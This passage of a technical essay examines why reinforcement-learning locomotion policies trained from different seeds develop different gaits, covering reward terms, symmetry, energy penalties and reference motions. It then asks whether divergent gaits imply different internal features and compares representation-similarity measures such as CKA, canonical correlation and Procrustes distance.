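Some peaks come from terms that designers add to the reward. Humanoid's standard reward includes a survival bonus of 5 for every step on which the body has not fallen. As Mania and colleagues point out, a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000, minus a small control penalty. One that tries to run and falls after 200 steps collects only 1,000 in bonuses, so it would need another 4,000 from forward motion, or 20 per step, to match standing still. Early attempts at walking usually end in a fall, so most small changes to a standing policy lower the return.

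Random search produced policies that stood still for the whole episode, so Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to evaluate the finished policies. This removed the reward for standing still, but their 100 humanoids still included some that hopped on one leg or walked backward. The bonus also distorts comparisons between methods. An earlier study used a return of 2,500 as its threshold, which is half of what a humanoid earns by standing still.

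### Mirror images

Left-right symmetry guarantees that some different gaits earn exactly the same return. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, give the conditions. Let g be the reflection that swaps left and right, so that applying it twice changes nothing. A task is symmetric if three things hold:

- The mirrored action in a mirrored state leads to the mirrored next state with the same probability as in the original.
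- Mirrored starting states are equally likely.
- Mirrored states and actions earn the same reward.

Now take any policy π and define its reflection as π′(s) = g π(g s). Suppose that π starts in state s₀ and chooses action a₀. In the mirrored state g s₀, the reflected policy chooses

π′(g s₀) = g π(g g s₀) = g π(s₀) = g a₀

which is the mirrored action. By the first condition, the next state is then the mirror image of the original next state, with the same probability. Repeating the argument at every step shows that π′ produces the mirror image of every episode of π, equally often and with the same rewards. The two policies therefore have the same expected return. If π limps on the left leg, π′ limps equally well on the right, and nothing in the reward can favor one over the other. The two-peak example has this property without its 0.2x term: the peaks move to 1 and −1, they are equally high,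 and half of the runs climb each.

Real training runs split this way. Su and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand on two feet and turn. In each of three runs, the robot kept one foot ahead of the other for balance, with the right foot forward in two runs and back in the third. The simulated infants that rolled only to the left or only to the right are a similar case.

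Mirror symmetry cannot explain every difference in gait. Reflecting a trot swaps the two diagonal pairs of legs, which gives the same trot half a cycle later. Reflecting a pace, a bound or a pronk also leaves the type of gait unchanged, so symmetry doesn't explain why one run trots and another paces. Mirror symmetry doesn't apply to HalfCheetah, which has no left and right.

A symmetric task always has a symmetric policy among its best ones, so the task does not require a lopsided one. One can construct the symmetric policy by taking a best policy, keeping its actions in half of the states and using the mirrored actions in the reflected states. This is difficult when a state is its own reflection, such as standing with the feet side by side. A deterministic symmetric policy must move both legs alike in that state, so it cannot begin a step with one foot. Su and colleagues solve this by giving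 the policy a clock signal that differs between the left and right halves of the gait cycle.

### Energy penalties and rough ground

Engineers who want natural gaits often make the robot pay for the energy it uses. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a simulated version of the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, with PPO. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward for each step was

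r = −20 |v − v\*| − 0.04 × P + 20 v\*

Here v is the forward speed, v\* is the target speed, P is the mechanical power of the motors, and the last term is a survival bonus. A robot that stands still without using energy gets −20v\* + 20v\* = 0, while one that walks at the target speed gets 20v\* minus the energy penalty. Training could therefore stall at standing still, but standing still earns much less reward here than on Humanoid. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and then began to move.

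The simulated robot's gait depended on the target speed. It walked at 0.375 meters per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, landing on all four feet at about the same time. The real robot used the same gaits. Without the energy term in the reward, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which wastes energy and can burn out a real robot's motors.

To explain the pattern, Fu and colleagues measured the energy use of a conventional controller they programmed to walk, trot or bounce. Each gait used less energy than the other two in its own range of speeds. An energy penalty thus acts like the 0.2x term by making one peak higher than the others. Where the ranges meet, two gaits use about the same energy, so the penalty makes little difference between them.

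Raising the reward for a gait doesn't guarantee that training will find it. When the team trained one policy for all speeds at once, the policy learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speed although bouncing would have used less energy. The team got one policy to use all three gaits only by first training it to imitate the three single-speed policies.

Terrain mattered as much as the energy penalty. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, even with the penalty. The successful policies had trained on slightly uneven terrain, which led them to lift their feet higher. A low shuffle that works on flat ground presumably catches on bumps, so here the environment rules out a gait that the reward allows. Fu and colleagues describe one policy for each speed, so their results show that gait depends on speed but don't show how often different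 seeds produce the same gait at a given speed.

A strong energy penalty can also create a new bad solution, because staying still uses the least energy. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, note that researchers usually keep the penalty small to avoid blocking learning, but that it then has little effect. They used a large penalty and applied external forces that kept the simulated body balanced and pushed it forward, gradually withdrawing this help as the policy improved. Policies trained without the help failed to move forward or keep their balance. Like a good starting point in the two-peak example, the assistance leads training past the bad solutions without removing them.

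### Symmetry terms

Yu and colleagues also penalized lopsided control. Their penalty compares the action in a mirrored state with the mirrored action in the original state. In the form that *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) uses for a humanoid, it is in essence the average of

‖π(g s) − g π(s)‖²

which is zero for a perfectly symmetric policy. Without such a term, Yu and colleagues found, training took significantly longer and produced asymmetric gaits.

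Two other common methods are data augmentation, which adds a mirrored copy of each experience to the training data, and symmetric networks, whose architecture makes lopsided policies impossible. Su and colleagues compared both with ordinary PPO on a robot that had to push open doors hinged on the left or right. The table gives their results for policies trained on both kinds of door, with three seeds per method. The last column is the difference between the success rates on left and right doors, as a percentage of their average.

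| Method | Average success | Standard deviation across seeds | Left-right difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 61% | 8 points | 12% |
| Data augmentation | 50% | 37 points | 4% |
| Symmetric network | 60% | 17 points | 2% |

Both methods made the policies more symmetric, but success rates varied more across seeds than with ordinary PPO, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The best symmetric policies succeeded about 75% of the time, against 70% for the best ordinary one. They also did better on the real robot, where ordinary PPO failed at both pushing doors and turning on two legs, while the policy trained with data augmentation completed the turn in nine of ten trials.

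Researchers disagree about how strictly to enforce symmetry. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) favors a symmetric network because a penalty constrained the policy too loosely. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) finds data augmentation most effective, and reports nearly symmetric behavior on a real robot that is not perfectly symmetric. Real motors and weight distributions always differ a little from side to side, which Su and colleagues suspect made their strictly symmetric policy less robust at turning on two legs. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) points out that it is unclear whether perfect symmetry is mechanically best for locomotion.

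A symmetric network can still produce a lopsided gait, even though its policy can't be lopsided. It has to respond to a mirrored state with a mirrored action, and it can do that while keeping whichever foot is already ahead in front. Such a policy contains both staggered gaits, and the starting position determines which one appears. The difference between seeds then becomes a difference between starting positions within one network. In Su and colleagues' turning task, however, the symmetric policies moved symmetrically. Symmetry terms also can't favor a trot over a pace, because each is its own mirror image.

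### Reference motions and randomized physics

Designers can choose the gait by giving the robot a reference motion to follow. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged Laikago with rough reference motions for a walk, a trot and a pace. The reward depends on how closely the robot follows the reference, with up to 0.4 for joint angles, 0.3 for position and 0.3 for orientation. The policy's inputs include the gait's number and a clock signal, and its output is a correction to the reference joint angles.

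The joint-angle part is 0.4 × exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the actual and the intended joint angles. Suppose the robot steps in place with a pacing gait when the sketch specifies a trot. Two legs are then in the wrong part of the cycle, and mid-step each of their knees is 0.7 radians off. This gives d² = 0.98, and the joint-angle part drops from 0.4 to about 0.06. The policy loses about a third of the possible reward at that moment, so the wrong gait is no longer competitive.

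Of the methods engineers use to control gaits, reference motions come closest to ruling out alternative gaits. They specify the gait in the task itself, so agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence of universality. The clock signal weakens that evidence most, because a network that receives the gait phase as an input doesn't have to compute it.

Randomized physics varies quantities such as mass, motor strength and delay in the simulator during training, so that the policy can cope with errors in the model of the robot. This should penalize exploits that depend on one exact value. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient for moving a policy to the real robot. Policies trained without it worked on the hardware, and in simulation the pacing robot could carry an extra load of about 20 kg. Policies with stiff motor settings, or without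 a measurement of body velocity, did not transfer reliably even with randomization. Varying quantities that did not matter made the policies more cautious, with little gain in robustness.

Because the sketches fixed the gait, these experiments can't show whether randomization makes seeds agree on one. Randomization may even work against symmetry. If the simulator varies the left and right joints separately, the body is no longer symmetric in any given episode. Su and colleagues give this as the likely reason their symmetric networks did better when trained on right-hand doors only.

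### Replicable algorithms

Theorists have asked for a guarantee that two runs produce the same policy. Under the definition that Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, adopt, an algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S₁; r) ≠ A(S₂; r)] ≤ ρ

Here S₁ and S₂ are two independent datasets from the same source, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, which both runs share. In reinforcement learning, this means that two runs with the same internal seed in the same environment must, with high probability, end in identical policies and not merely similar returns, even though the environment's randomness gives them different experience.

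The main tool is rounding to a random grid. Suppose two runs estimate the same number as 0.52 and 0.54. Each run rounds its estimate to the middle of a grid cell of width 0.1, and the shared seed determines where the grid lies. A cell boundary falls between the two estimates with probability 0.02 / 0.1 = 20%. In the other 80% of cases, both runs get exactly the same number. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05, and a coarser grid makes the runs agree more often but increases this error.

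Earlier guarantees of agreement between runs covered only problems small enough to list every state and action. Eaton and colleagues prove the first ones for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of fixed features given to the algorithm in advance. Their method uses a replicable form of regression. The data needed for the regression's guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features, so ten times as many features require a thousand times as much data. Reducing the chance of disagreement from 10% to 1% takes roughly a hundred times as much.

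These theorems don't cover deep networks. The regression has a single best solution, so two large data sets lead to nearby estimates that rounding can merge. A network's return can have two peaks, and if two runs climb different ones, rounding cannot merge the results. The theory also assumes that the features are known, but a network learns its own. Eaton and colleagues still report experiments in which their methods led to more consistent neural policies.

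Replicability also differs from the agreement across seeds that seed studies measure, because it holds the internal seed fixed and varies the data. A perfectly replicable algorithm could produce a trot every time with seed 1 and a pace every time with seed 2. Two laboratories using the same seed would then agree on the gait, even though the other seed would produce a different one.

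## If two policies move differently, must they work differently inside?

If one seed produces a trot and another a pace, the two networks may still have learned the same features, so the difference in gait does not show that universality fails for control. Only under narrow conditions do different movements imply different functions, meaning that the two policies would respond differently to the same input. Even if the policies do compute different functions, it does not follow that they use different features.

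### From different movements to different functions

Take two deterministic policies, π₁ and π₂, which always give the same command for the same input. Start both robots in exactly the same state, in a simulator where the next state depends only on the current state and the command:

next state = f(state, command)

If the robots end up moving differently, there is a last moment when both are in the same state, s. One step later they are in different states. If the two policies had given the same command in s, f would have produced the same next state for both. So π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s), which means the policies are different functions, and they differ at a state that both robots reached.

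The "same start" has to include everything that influences the commands. If a policy has a clock or a memory, two robots in the same posture can still be in different states. The argument also fails for policies that choose their actions partly at random, because two copies of the same policy can move differently by chance.

Even when the argument works, it shows only that two policies differ, not by how much or in what respect. The disagreement at s may be tiny, since small differences in a simulated body can grow until the trajectories look nothing alike. Two networks trained from different seeds will also almost never produce exactly the same outputs, so the argument applies to nearly every pair of policies, including pairs that trot in the same style.

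### One policy with several gaits

If the two robots start in different states, different movements don't even show that the policies are different functions, because one policy can have several stable gaits. HalfCheetah's two feet provide a simple model. Let ψ be the offset between their landings, and suppose that the policy and the body together change it at the rate

dψ/dt = −sin 2ψ

The offset between the feet stops changing at 0°, 90° and 180°. Small deviations from 0° and 180° shrink, while small deviations from 90° grow. Under the same policy, the feet therefore end up landing together if the run starts with an offset of 80°, and alternating if it starts at 100°.

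The four-legged robot of Zhang and colleagues, which settled into different gaits from different starting states, behaves much like this. Each leg has an oscillator whose phase cycles from 0 to 2π, faster or slower depending on the force on that leg's foot. The policy receives the four phases as inputs, and the starting states differed in these phases.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off the influence of the feet on the oscillators. The same network then followed whatever leg timing the oscillators started with, so a single set of weights produced a wide range of gaits.

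A fair comparison of two seeds starts both policies from the same set of states. We would learn more by starting each policy from the middle of the other's stride. If a policy that normally paces takes over a robot mid-trot and keeps trotting, it can produce both gaits, and the seeds may differ only in which gait they produce from a standing start.

### From different functions to different features

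Two policies that move differently from the same starting state must differ somewhere in their mechanisms, because networks with the same features, circuits and readout (the final set of weights) compute the same function. But the policies may differ only in the readout and have identical features.

Suppose that the last hidden layer of a network contains two features, sin φ and cos φ, where φ is the gait phase. Let each leg swing back and forth as sin(φ + θ), where θ is that leg's offset within the cycle. A standard identity gives

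sin(φ + θ) = cos θ × sin φ + sin θ × cos φ

The readout therefore needs two weights per leg: cos θ for the first feature and sin θ for the second. With the offsets of the ideal gaits, the weights are:

| Leg | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Left front | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Right hind | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Left hind | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

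Changing the signs of the two hind-leg weights turns the trot into a pace without changing the features. These three gaits don't use cos φ, but a walk does, because a leg that moves a quarter of a cycle later than the right front leg has θ = −π/2, so its weights are (0, −1).

Real policies are more complicated. A typical four-legged robot has twelve joints, and their angles don't follow pure sine waves. The policy also has to correct for disturbances. A trotting robot stands on diagonal pairs of legs and a pacing robot stands on one side at a time, so the two need different corrections when they tip sideways. The example proves that different gaits can share features, but not that trained networks do share them.

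### Where the phase comes from

The example takes the phase φ as given, but a network with no memory and no clock has to infer it from the current joint angles and velocities. How those readings relate to the phase depends on the gait, so the gait could affect the features themselves, or at least the circuits that compute them.

The same four legs show how. Let q be the angle of each leg, so that q = sin(φ + θ). In a trot, the network can recover sin φ by averaging over the legs, with a minus sign for the two that swing the opposite way:

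sin φ = ¼ (right front − left front − right hind + left hind)

In a pace, the hind legs change sign:

sin φ = ¼ (right front − left front + right hind − left hind)

For a pacing robot, the trot formula gives zero at every moment, because the front legs contribute 2 sin φ and the hind legs contribute −2 sin φ. The corresponding formula for cos φ, which uses the joint velocities, also gives zero. A network that had learned to compute the phase of a trot this way would therefore have no phase signal during a pace.

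Some ways of computing the phase work for any of the three gaits. The angle of the right front leg alone equals sin φ in all of them, so three networks could use the same circuit. But if the sensors are noisy, averaging over four legs halves the typical error, so training may favor the formulas that work for only one gait.

Whether the trot formula and the pace formula compute the same feature depends on how one identifies features. While each robot uses its own gait, both networks contain a signal that equals sin φ. If matching values during the gait are enough, the networks share a feature and differ in the circuit that computes it. As functions of the joint angles, however, the signals differ, because one compares the diagonal pairs of legs and the other compares the left side with the right. They would not match if both networks were given the same set of body states.

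*Imitation Learning from MPC for Quadrupedal Multi-Gait Control* (2021) trains a network to copy a conventional controller that plans its movements ahead and can use several gaits. The paper notes that the network has difficulty working out from the time and the current state which legs to move, so the paper gives it the phase of each leg as an input.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, gave their simulated A1 robot a clock signal, encoded as a sine and cosine. Without this input, the robot failed to learn a cyclic motion. The team then measured how strongly the policy's commands depended on each input. The clock accounted for 28% of the total dependence in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. It mattered most around the moments when feet touched down or lifted off.

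A network can nevertheless produce several gaits without a clock. Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025), in *APEX*, trained one network to pace, pronk, trot and canter. Its inputs were the direction of gravity, the joint angles and velocities, its own previous action, and a number that selected the gait. Early in training, they added joint angles from recorded motions to the network's commands, then gradually reduced this contribution to zero. The finished policy performed all four gaits on a real Unitree Go2 robot and switched directly between them.

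The state of the body and one previous action are therefore enough to time the legs in four different gaits. These experiments don't show whether the network computes a single phase feature for all of them. It could instead use the number that selects the gait to switch between formulas, such as the two for the trot and the pace.

HalfCheetah's policy receives no phase signal either, and *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reports a roughly periodic phase structure inside one trained network. Periodic activity alone would be weak evidence of a phase feature, because a memoryless network's hidden activity repeats whenever its inputs repeat, even if its weights are random. Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, found that one policy's hidden activity oscillated at close to the robot's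 footstep frequency and at twice that frequency, but their network received phase signals as inputs.

The sensor study offers some indirect evidence on the objection. Yu, Yang and colleagues compared twelve trotting policies with twelve bounding policies. Both kinds relied mainly on the joint angles, the direction of gravity and the velocity of the body, but they weighted individual joints differently. The rear hips mattered more in trotting, and the front knees mattered more than the rear knees in bounding. This is roughly what one would expect if the two gaits used the same kinds of information in different formulas.

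However, integrated gradients, the method used for this measurement, gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. It therefore shows how commands depend on inputs, but not which features lie in between. These networks also didn't have to infer the phase, because the clock supplied it.

### Gaits without hidden features

Linear policies are a simple test of whether different gaits require different features. When Mania and colleagues trained humanoids with linear policies, different seeds produced different gaits, even though the policies had no hidden layer and therefore no hidden features that could differ.

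Linear policies are also strong enough to be relevant. The best ones averaged returns of more than 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest in the literature at the time. For this task, the policies first subtracted a running average from each input and divided the result by that input's spread. The averages came from the states visited during that run, so they could differ between seeds, but this step only shifts and rescales each input separately.

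A linear policy does not need a separate phase feature, because the two formulas for sin φ are weighted sums of joint angles. Its weights can combine inferring the phase and timing the legs in one step. This is a counterexample to the claim that gaits cannot diverge unless hidden features do. It doesn't show what happens in deep networks, which have room for different features and may well learn them.

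Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensor inputs. Their controller sets a target angle for each joint i by

target angle = aᵢ × sin(φᵢ + θᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the amplitude of the joint's motion, bᵢ is its center and θᵢ is the joint's offset in the cycle. The phase φᵢ advances at one speed in the swing part of the cycle and another in the stance part, and all joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm chose these parameters, about a dozen for a typical task, by trying different values and comparing returns.

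With ten seeds per method, these oscillators performed about as well as PPO across HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer, but did not match SAC's best results. SAC moved a cat-sized four-legged robot faster in simulation, at 0.81 meters per second against the oscillators' 0.55, but on the real robot it reached only 0.04 meters per second, against 0.36 for the oscillators.

The formula is almost the same as in the sine example, and the offsets θᵢ coordinate the joints. A simple rhythm with adjustable offsets is therefore a workable controller for these bodies. The result also suggests that the standard tasks require few features. If such a rhythm is enough to make HalfCheetah run, networks need to represent little else, and they may differ in many ways that hardly affect the return.

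The comparison with neural policies is imperfect. A low-level controller still measured the joint angles to reach the targets, and random pushes reduced performance because the oscillators could not react to them. The oscillators also have a clock, whereas an ordinary HalfCheetah policy does not and must infer its place in the cycle from the body's state, so the objection about inferring the phase still stands.

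### One network, many gaits

A single network can also perform many gaits on command. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained a policy with three hidden layers for the Unitree Go1. The user sets the timing offsets between the feet to make the robot trot, pace, bound, pronk or use a gait in between, such as a gallop. For each foot, the network receives the sine of that foot's position in the cycle, which is the sin(φ + θ) of the example, so it doesn't need to infer the phase or shift it from leg to leg.

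The eleven-gait controller of Bellegarda and Ijspeert leaves even less of the gait to the network. Four oscillators, one per leg, pull each other toward the timing of the chosen gait, while the network sets each leg's step size and frequency and the style of the movement. The robot climbed stairs with a pattern absent from training, in which three legs move together and the fourth follows half a cycle later. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports a single policy that follows speed and turning commands in five gaits.

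The three best-documented controllers differ in how much they reveal to the network about timing.

| Controller | Gaits | What the network receives about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Margolis and Agrawal | Trot, pace, bound, pronk and gaits in between | A timing signal for each foot |
| Bellegarda and Ijspeert | Eleven | The oscillator phases and the number of the gait |
| Sood and colleagues | Pace, pronk, trot, canter | The number of the gait, but no phase |

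All three show that a network can change gait without changing its weights. In the first two, however, the timing comes from outside the network, so they reveal little about how a network would compute the phase. The third is the most relevant because its network has to get the phase from the body.

Even this network is limited evidence about separate runs. A network can use the same weights for several gaits without sharing features between them. For example, it could keep one group of neurons for trotting and another for pacing, and use the gait number to switch between them. Training one network on several gaits also favors reusing features, which training separate networks on one gait each does not.

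### Strong and weak universality

How strongly divergent gaits count against universality also depends on which version of it is meant. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the networks' solutions, but each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

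Chughtai and colleagues tested both claims on small networks that learned to combine operations, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Given two shuffles, the network had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They found that the trained networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and pick the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

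This algorithm can use several families of matrices. The simplest gives each shuffle a single number, +1 or −1, while others use matrices with four, five or six rows. All the networks the team examined used the algorithm, but they used different families. Across 50 seeds, networks most often used two families, typically the single numbers and one of the two four-row families. Others used more families or different ones, but no network used the six-row family. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the results supported weak universality and contradicted the strong version.

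Strong universality can be read strictly or more loosely when applied to gaits. Under the strict reading, circuits include the readout, so policies trained in the same way should compute the same function. One well-documented pair of different gaits would refute this, and so would two mirrored versions of the same limp. The looser reading covers only the hidden features and lets the readout vary.

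| Version | Prediction for two policies with different gaits |
|---|---|
| Strong, including the readout | Such pairs should not occur |
| Strong, features only | Same hidden features, different readouts |
| Weak | Same general method, but possibly different features and circuits |

The trot and pace formulas for sin φ illustrate the weak version. They have different signs, but both follow the same rule of combining the legs so that their swings add up instead of canceling. Someone who knew this rule and the robot's gait could predict the formula before examining the network. If researchers found such regularities, knowledge from one policy would carry over to others, even though the features were not identical.

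Every successful network in the shuffling task gives the right answer, so its outputs don't show which matrices it learned. In locomotion, some of the differences in what networks learn are visible in how they move. Gaits that vary with the seed are therefore close to what we would expect under weak universality.

Weak universality is hard to refute. If "common principles" only means that the legs move in a cycle, any two walking policies will satisfy it. To test it, researchers would have to state the principles in advance and then check for them in networks trained from new seeds.

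### Divergent gaits as evidence

The features-only version is the most useful one to weigh against seed variance, because it makes a definite claim without forbidding different gaits. Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change one's confidence in it. Suppose that someone starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that independently trained policies share their hidden features. Suppose also that this person would expect different seeds to produce different gaits with probability 0.8 if features are shared, and 0.9 if they are not. After seeing different gaits, the probability of shared features is

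(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47

The numbers are illustrative, but both likelihoods are high and close together because rewards usually don't specify a gait, and chance events in training can determine it whether or not the networks share features. The second likelihood is a little higher because differences in features would give the runs one more way to diverge. Only the ratio between the two matters, so 0.4 and 0.45 would give the same answer.

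With these numbers, agreement between seeds would be more informative than divergence. If all seeds produced the same gait, the likelihood of that result would be 0.2 with shared features and 0.1 without them, and the probability of shared features would rise to about 0.67. This applies only where the reward leaves the gait open, not where designers supply a reference motion.

After the first few robots, finding different gaits across seeds in another one would probably strengthen the case very little, because the results would probably share a cause: rewards rarely specify a gait. If ten robots all showed such differences, multiplying the likelihoods as though the results were independent would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.24. With a shared cause, the drop should be smaller.

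Evidence about what the policies use would count for more than a difference in how they move. Suppose that one seed produces a bouncing gait that fails without a reading of the body's rotation speed, while another produces a shuffle whose commands stay the same when experimenters scramble that reading. This result might have a probability of perhaps 0.2 if the networks share their features and 0.6 if they don't. The probability of shared features would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Shared features would still be possible because the shuffling network might represent the rotation but give it no weight in the readout.

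Raffin and colleagues found something like this in trained policies. Ordinary SAC policies were highly sensitive to the first number in their input, but SAC policies trained with noise added to that number learned to disregard it. This difference came from the training conditions, not the seed.

The trotting and bounding policies allow a closer comparison. Yu, Yang and colleagues trained a trotting policy without the body's rotation speed and several other readings, and it performed about 99% as well as a policy with every sensor. They kept the rotation speed in the reduced set of inputs for bounding, so the experiment doesn't show whether bounding needs it.

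## How can the insides of two control policies be compared?

To find out whether two policies share features, researchers have to look at their hidden layers. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work.

### Why weights don't line up

Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the table of weights but not the network's output. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so even two networks that compute the same function will almost never have matching tables.

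Many networks can also have their weights rescaled without changing their output. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, it contributes 3 × 2x = 6x for a positive input x. An incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6 give the same result. Tanh units can't be rescaled this way, but reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

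Researchers can search for the rearrangement that brings two sets of weights closest together, but a mismatch may remain even when the networks behave alike. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports such a search for four pairs of small networks that track nested brackets. Three pairs passed a strict test of matching behavior, but the largest remaining mismatch in their weights was over 260 times the limit set in advance. Some of the mismatch came from parts the networks hardly used, whose weights training barely constrains.

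Most methods therefore compare what the units do when both networks receive the same inputs.

### Linear CKA

The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one makes a table of hidden activity with a row for each input and a column for each unit, then subtracts each column's average. If the two tables are X and Y, the linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

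Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY compares a unit from one network with a unit from the other, and is large if the two units rise and fall together. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A network might have two hidden units whose activations are sin φ and cos φ, where φ is the phase of the gait cycle. At phases 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, its activation table X has the rows (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). XᵀX then has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm ‖XᵀX‖ is √8.

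If a second network has the same features rotated by 45 degrees, its units are (sin φ + cos φ)/√2 and (cos φ − sin φ)/√2, and no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. But the four entries of XᵀY are all √2 or −√2, so their squares add up to 8 and CKA = 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1. Rotating the features therefore doesn't change CKA, and neither does reordering the units, for the same reason.

Now suppose the second network contains only sin φ. The entries of XᵀY are 2 and 0, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 2, so CKA = 4 / (√8 × 2) ≈ 0.71. This score could be read as substantial agreement even though the second network lacks cos φ, which a walk needs.

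CKA also depends on how strongly each feature varies. If the sine unit's activations are three times as large in both networks, CKA rises to 0.99, even though the second network still has no cos φ.

### Two alternatives and a test of all three

Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one table to lie as close as possible to the other and measures what difference remains. It runs from 0 to 2 if both tables have the same overall size. On the phase example, the three measures give:

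| Comparison | CKA | Average canonical correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (sin φ, cos φ) and a rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (sin φ, cos φ) and sin φ alone | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| (3 sin φ, cos φ) and 3 sin φ alone | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Canonical correlation gives every independent direction the same weight, even if its activity is weak, so noise can affect the result as much as an important feature does. CKA is dominated by the most active directions, which is the opposite weakness.

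Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that both weaknesses matter in practice. They first tested whether each measure ignores a change of seed. For pairs of BERT language models that differed only in the seed, a weighted form of canonical correlation rated the seventh layer of one network as further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes fell between the two.

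They then tested whether the measures detect real damage. They deleted directions from a BERT layer, starting with the least active, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. With CKA, this required deleting 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read the sentiment of a sentence from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached the same threshold at about 85% of directions deleted and 70% accuracy, and weighted canonical correlation reached it at about 55% deleted and 75% accuracy.

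The seed test assumes that networks with different seeds learn similar representations, which is the claim a study of universality is meant to test. Ding and colleagues therefore also checked the measures against the networks' performance. Among 100 BERT models that differed in the seed of their final training stage, all three measures tracked accuracy on a set of misleading sentences moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57. When the seed of the first training stage varied too, the correlations on two other difficult test sets were at most 0.24. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks will respond alike to unfamiliar inputs, such as the states a robot passes through when it stumbles.

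### Agreement up to rotation

The proposal that networks with different seeds learn the same features in rotated coordinates rests mainly on results from nine small Pythia language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests the proposal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At most layers, an autoencoder trained on one model rebuilt the activity of the others worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

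Good reconstruction is a lenient test, however, because in the bracket-tracking networks the autoencoder also recovered 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activity. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. In the Pythia models, the average correlation on this test rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The evidence for agreement up to rotation is thus much stronger for the overall pattern of activity than for individual features.

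A match up to rotation also means something different for control policies than for the Pythia models. The Pythia models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a shared stream of activity with no preferred axes. An ordinary policy network applies ReLU or tanh to each unit separately, so adjusting the incoming weights generally cannot rotate its hidden layer. The next layer can still undo a rotation, so two policies that match up to rotation make the same information available to their next layers, but they may have computed it in different ways.

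### Probes, stitching and dynamics

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a named quantity, such as gait phase, from a network's hidden activity. If probes can predict the phase in two policies, the hidden layers of both contain information about it, though neither network necessarily uses that information. The trot and pace formulas for sin φ are weighted sums of leg angles, so a linear probe could succeed on the raw inputs alone. A probe on a hidden layer is therefore only interesting if it predicts the phase better than a probe on the raw inputs.

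Stitching connects the early layers of one policy to the late layers of another through a newly trained linear layer. If the robot still walks under the combined network, the late layers can work with the other policy's features. Stitching could reveal differences that similarity scores miss. Suppose the early layers compute the gait phase with a formula that works only for a trot, and the late layers produce a pace. As soon as the robot starts to pace, the phase signal vanishes, and the robot will probably stumble.

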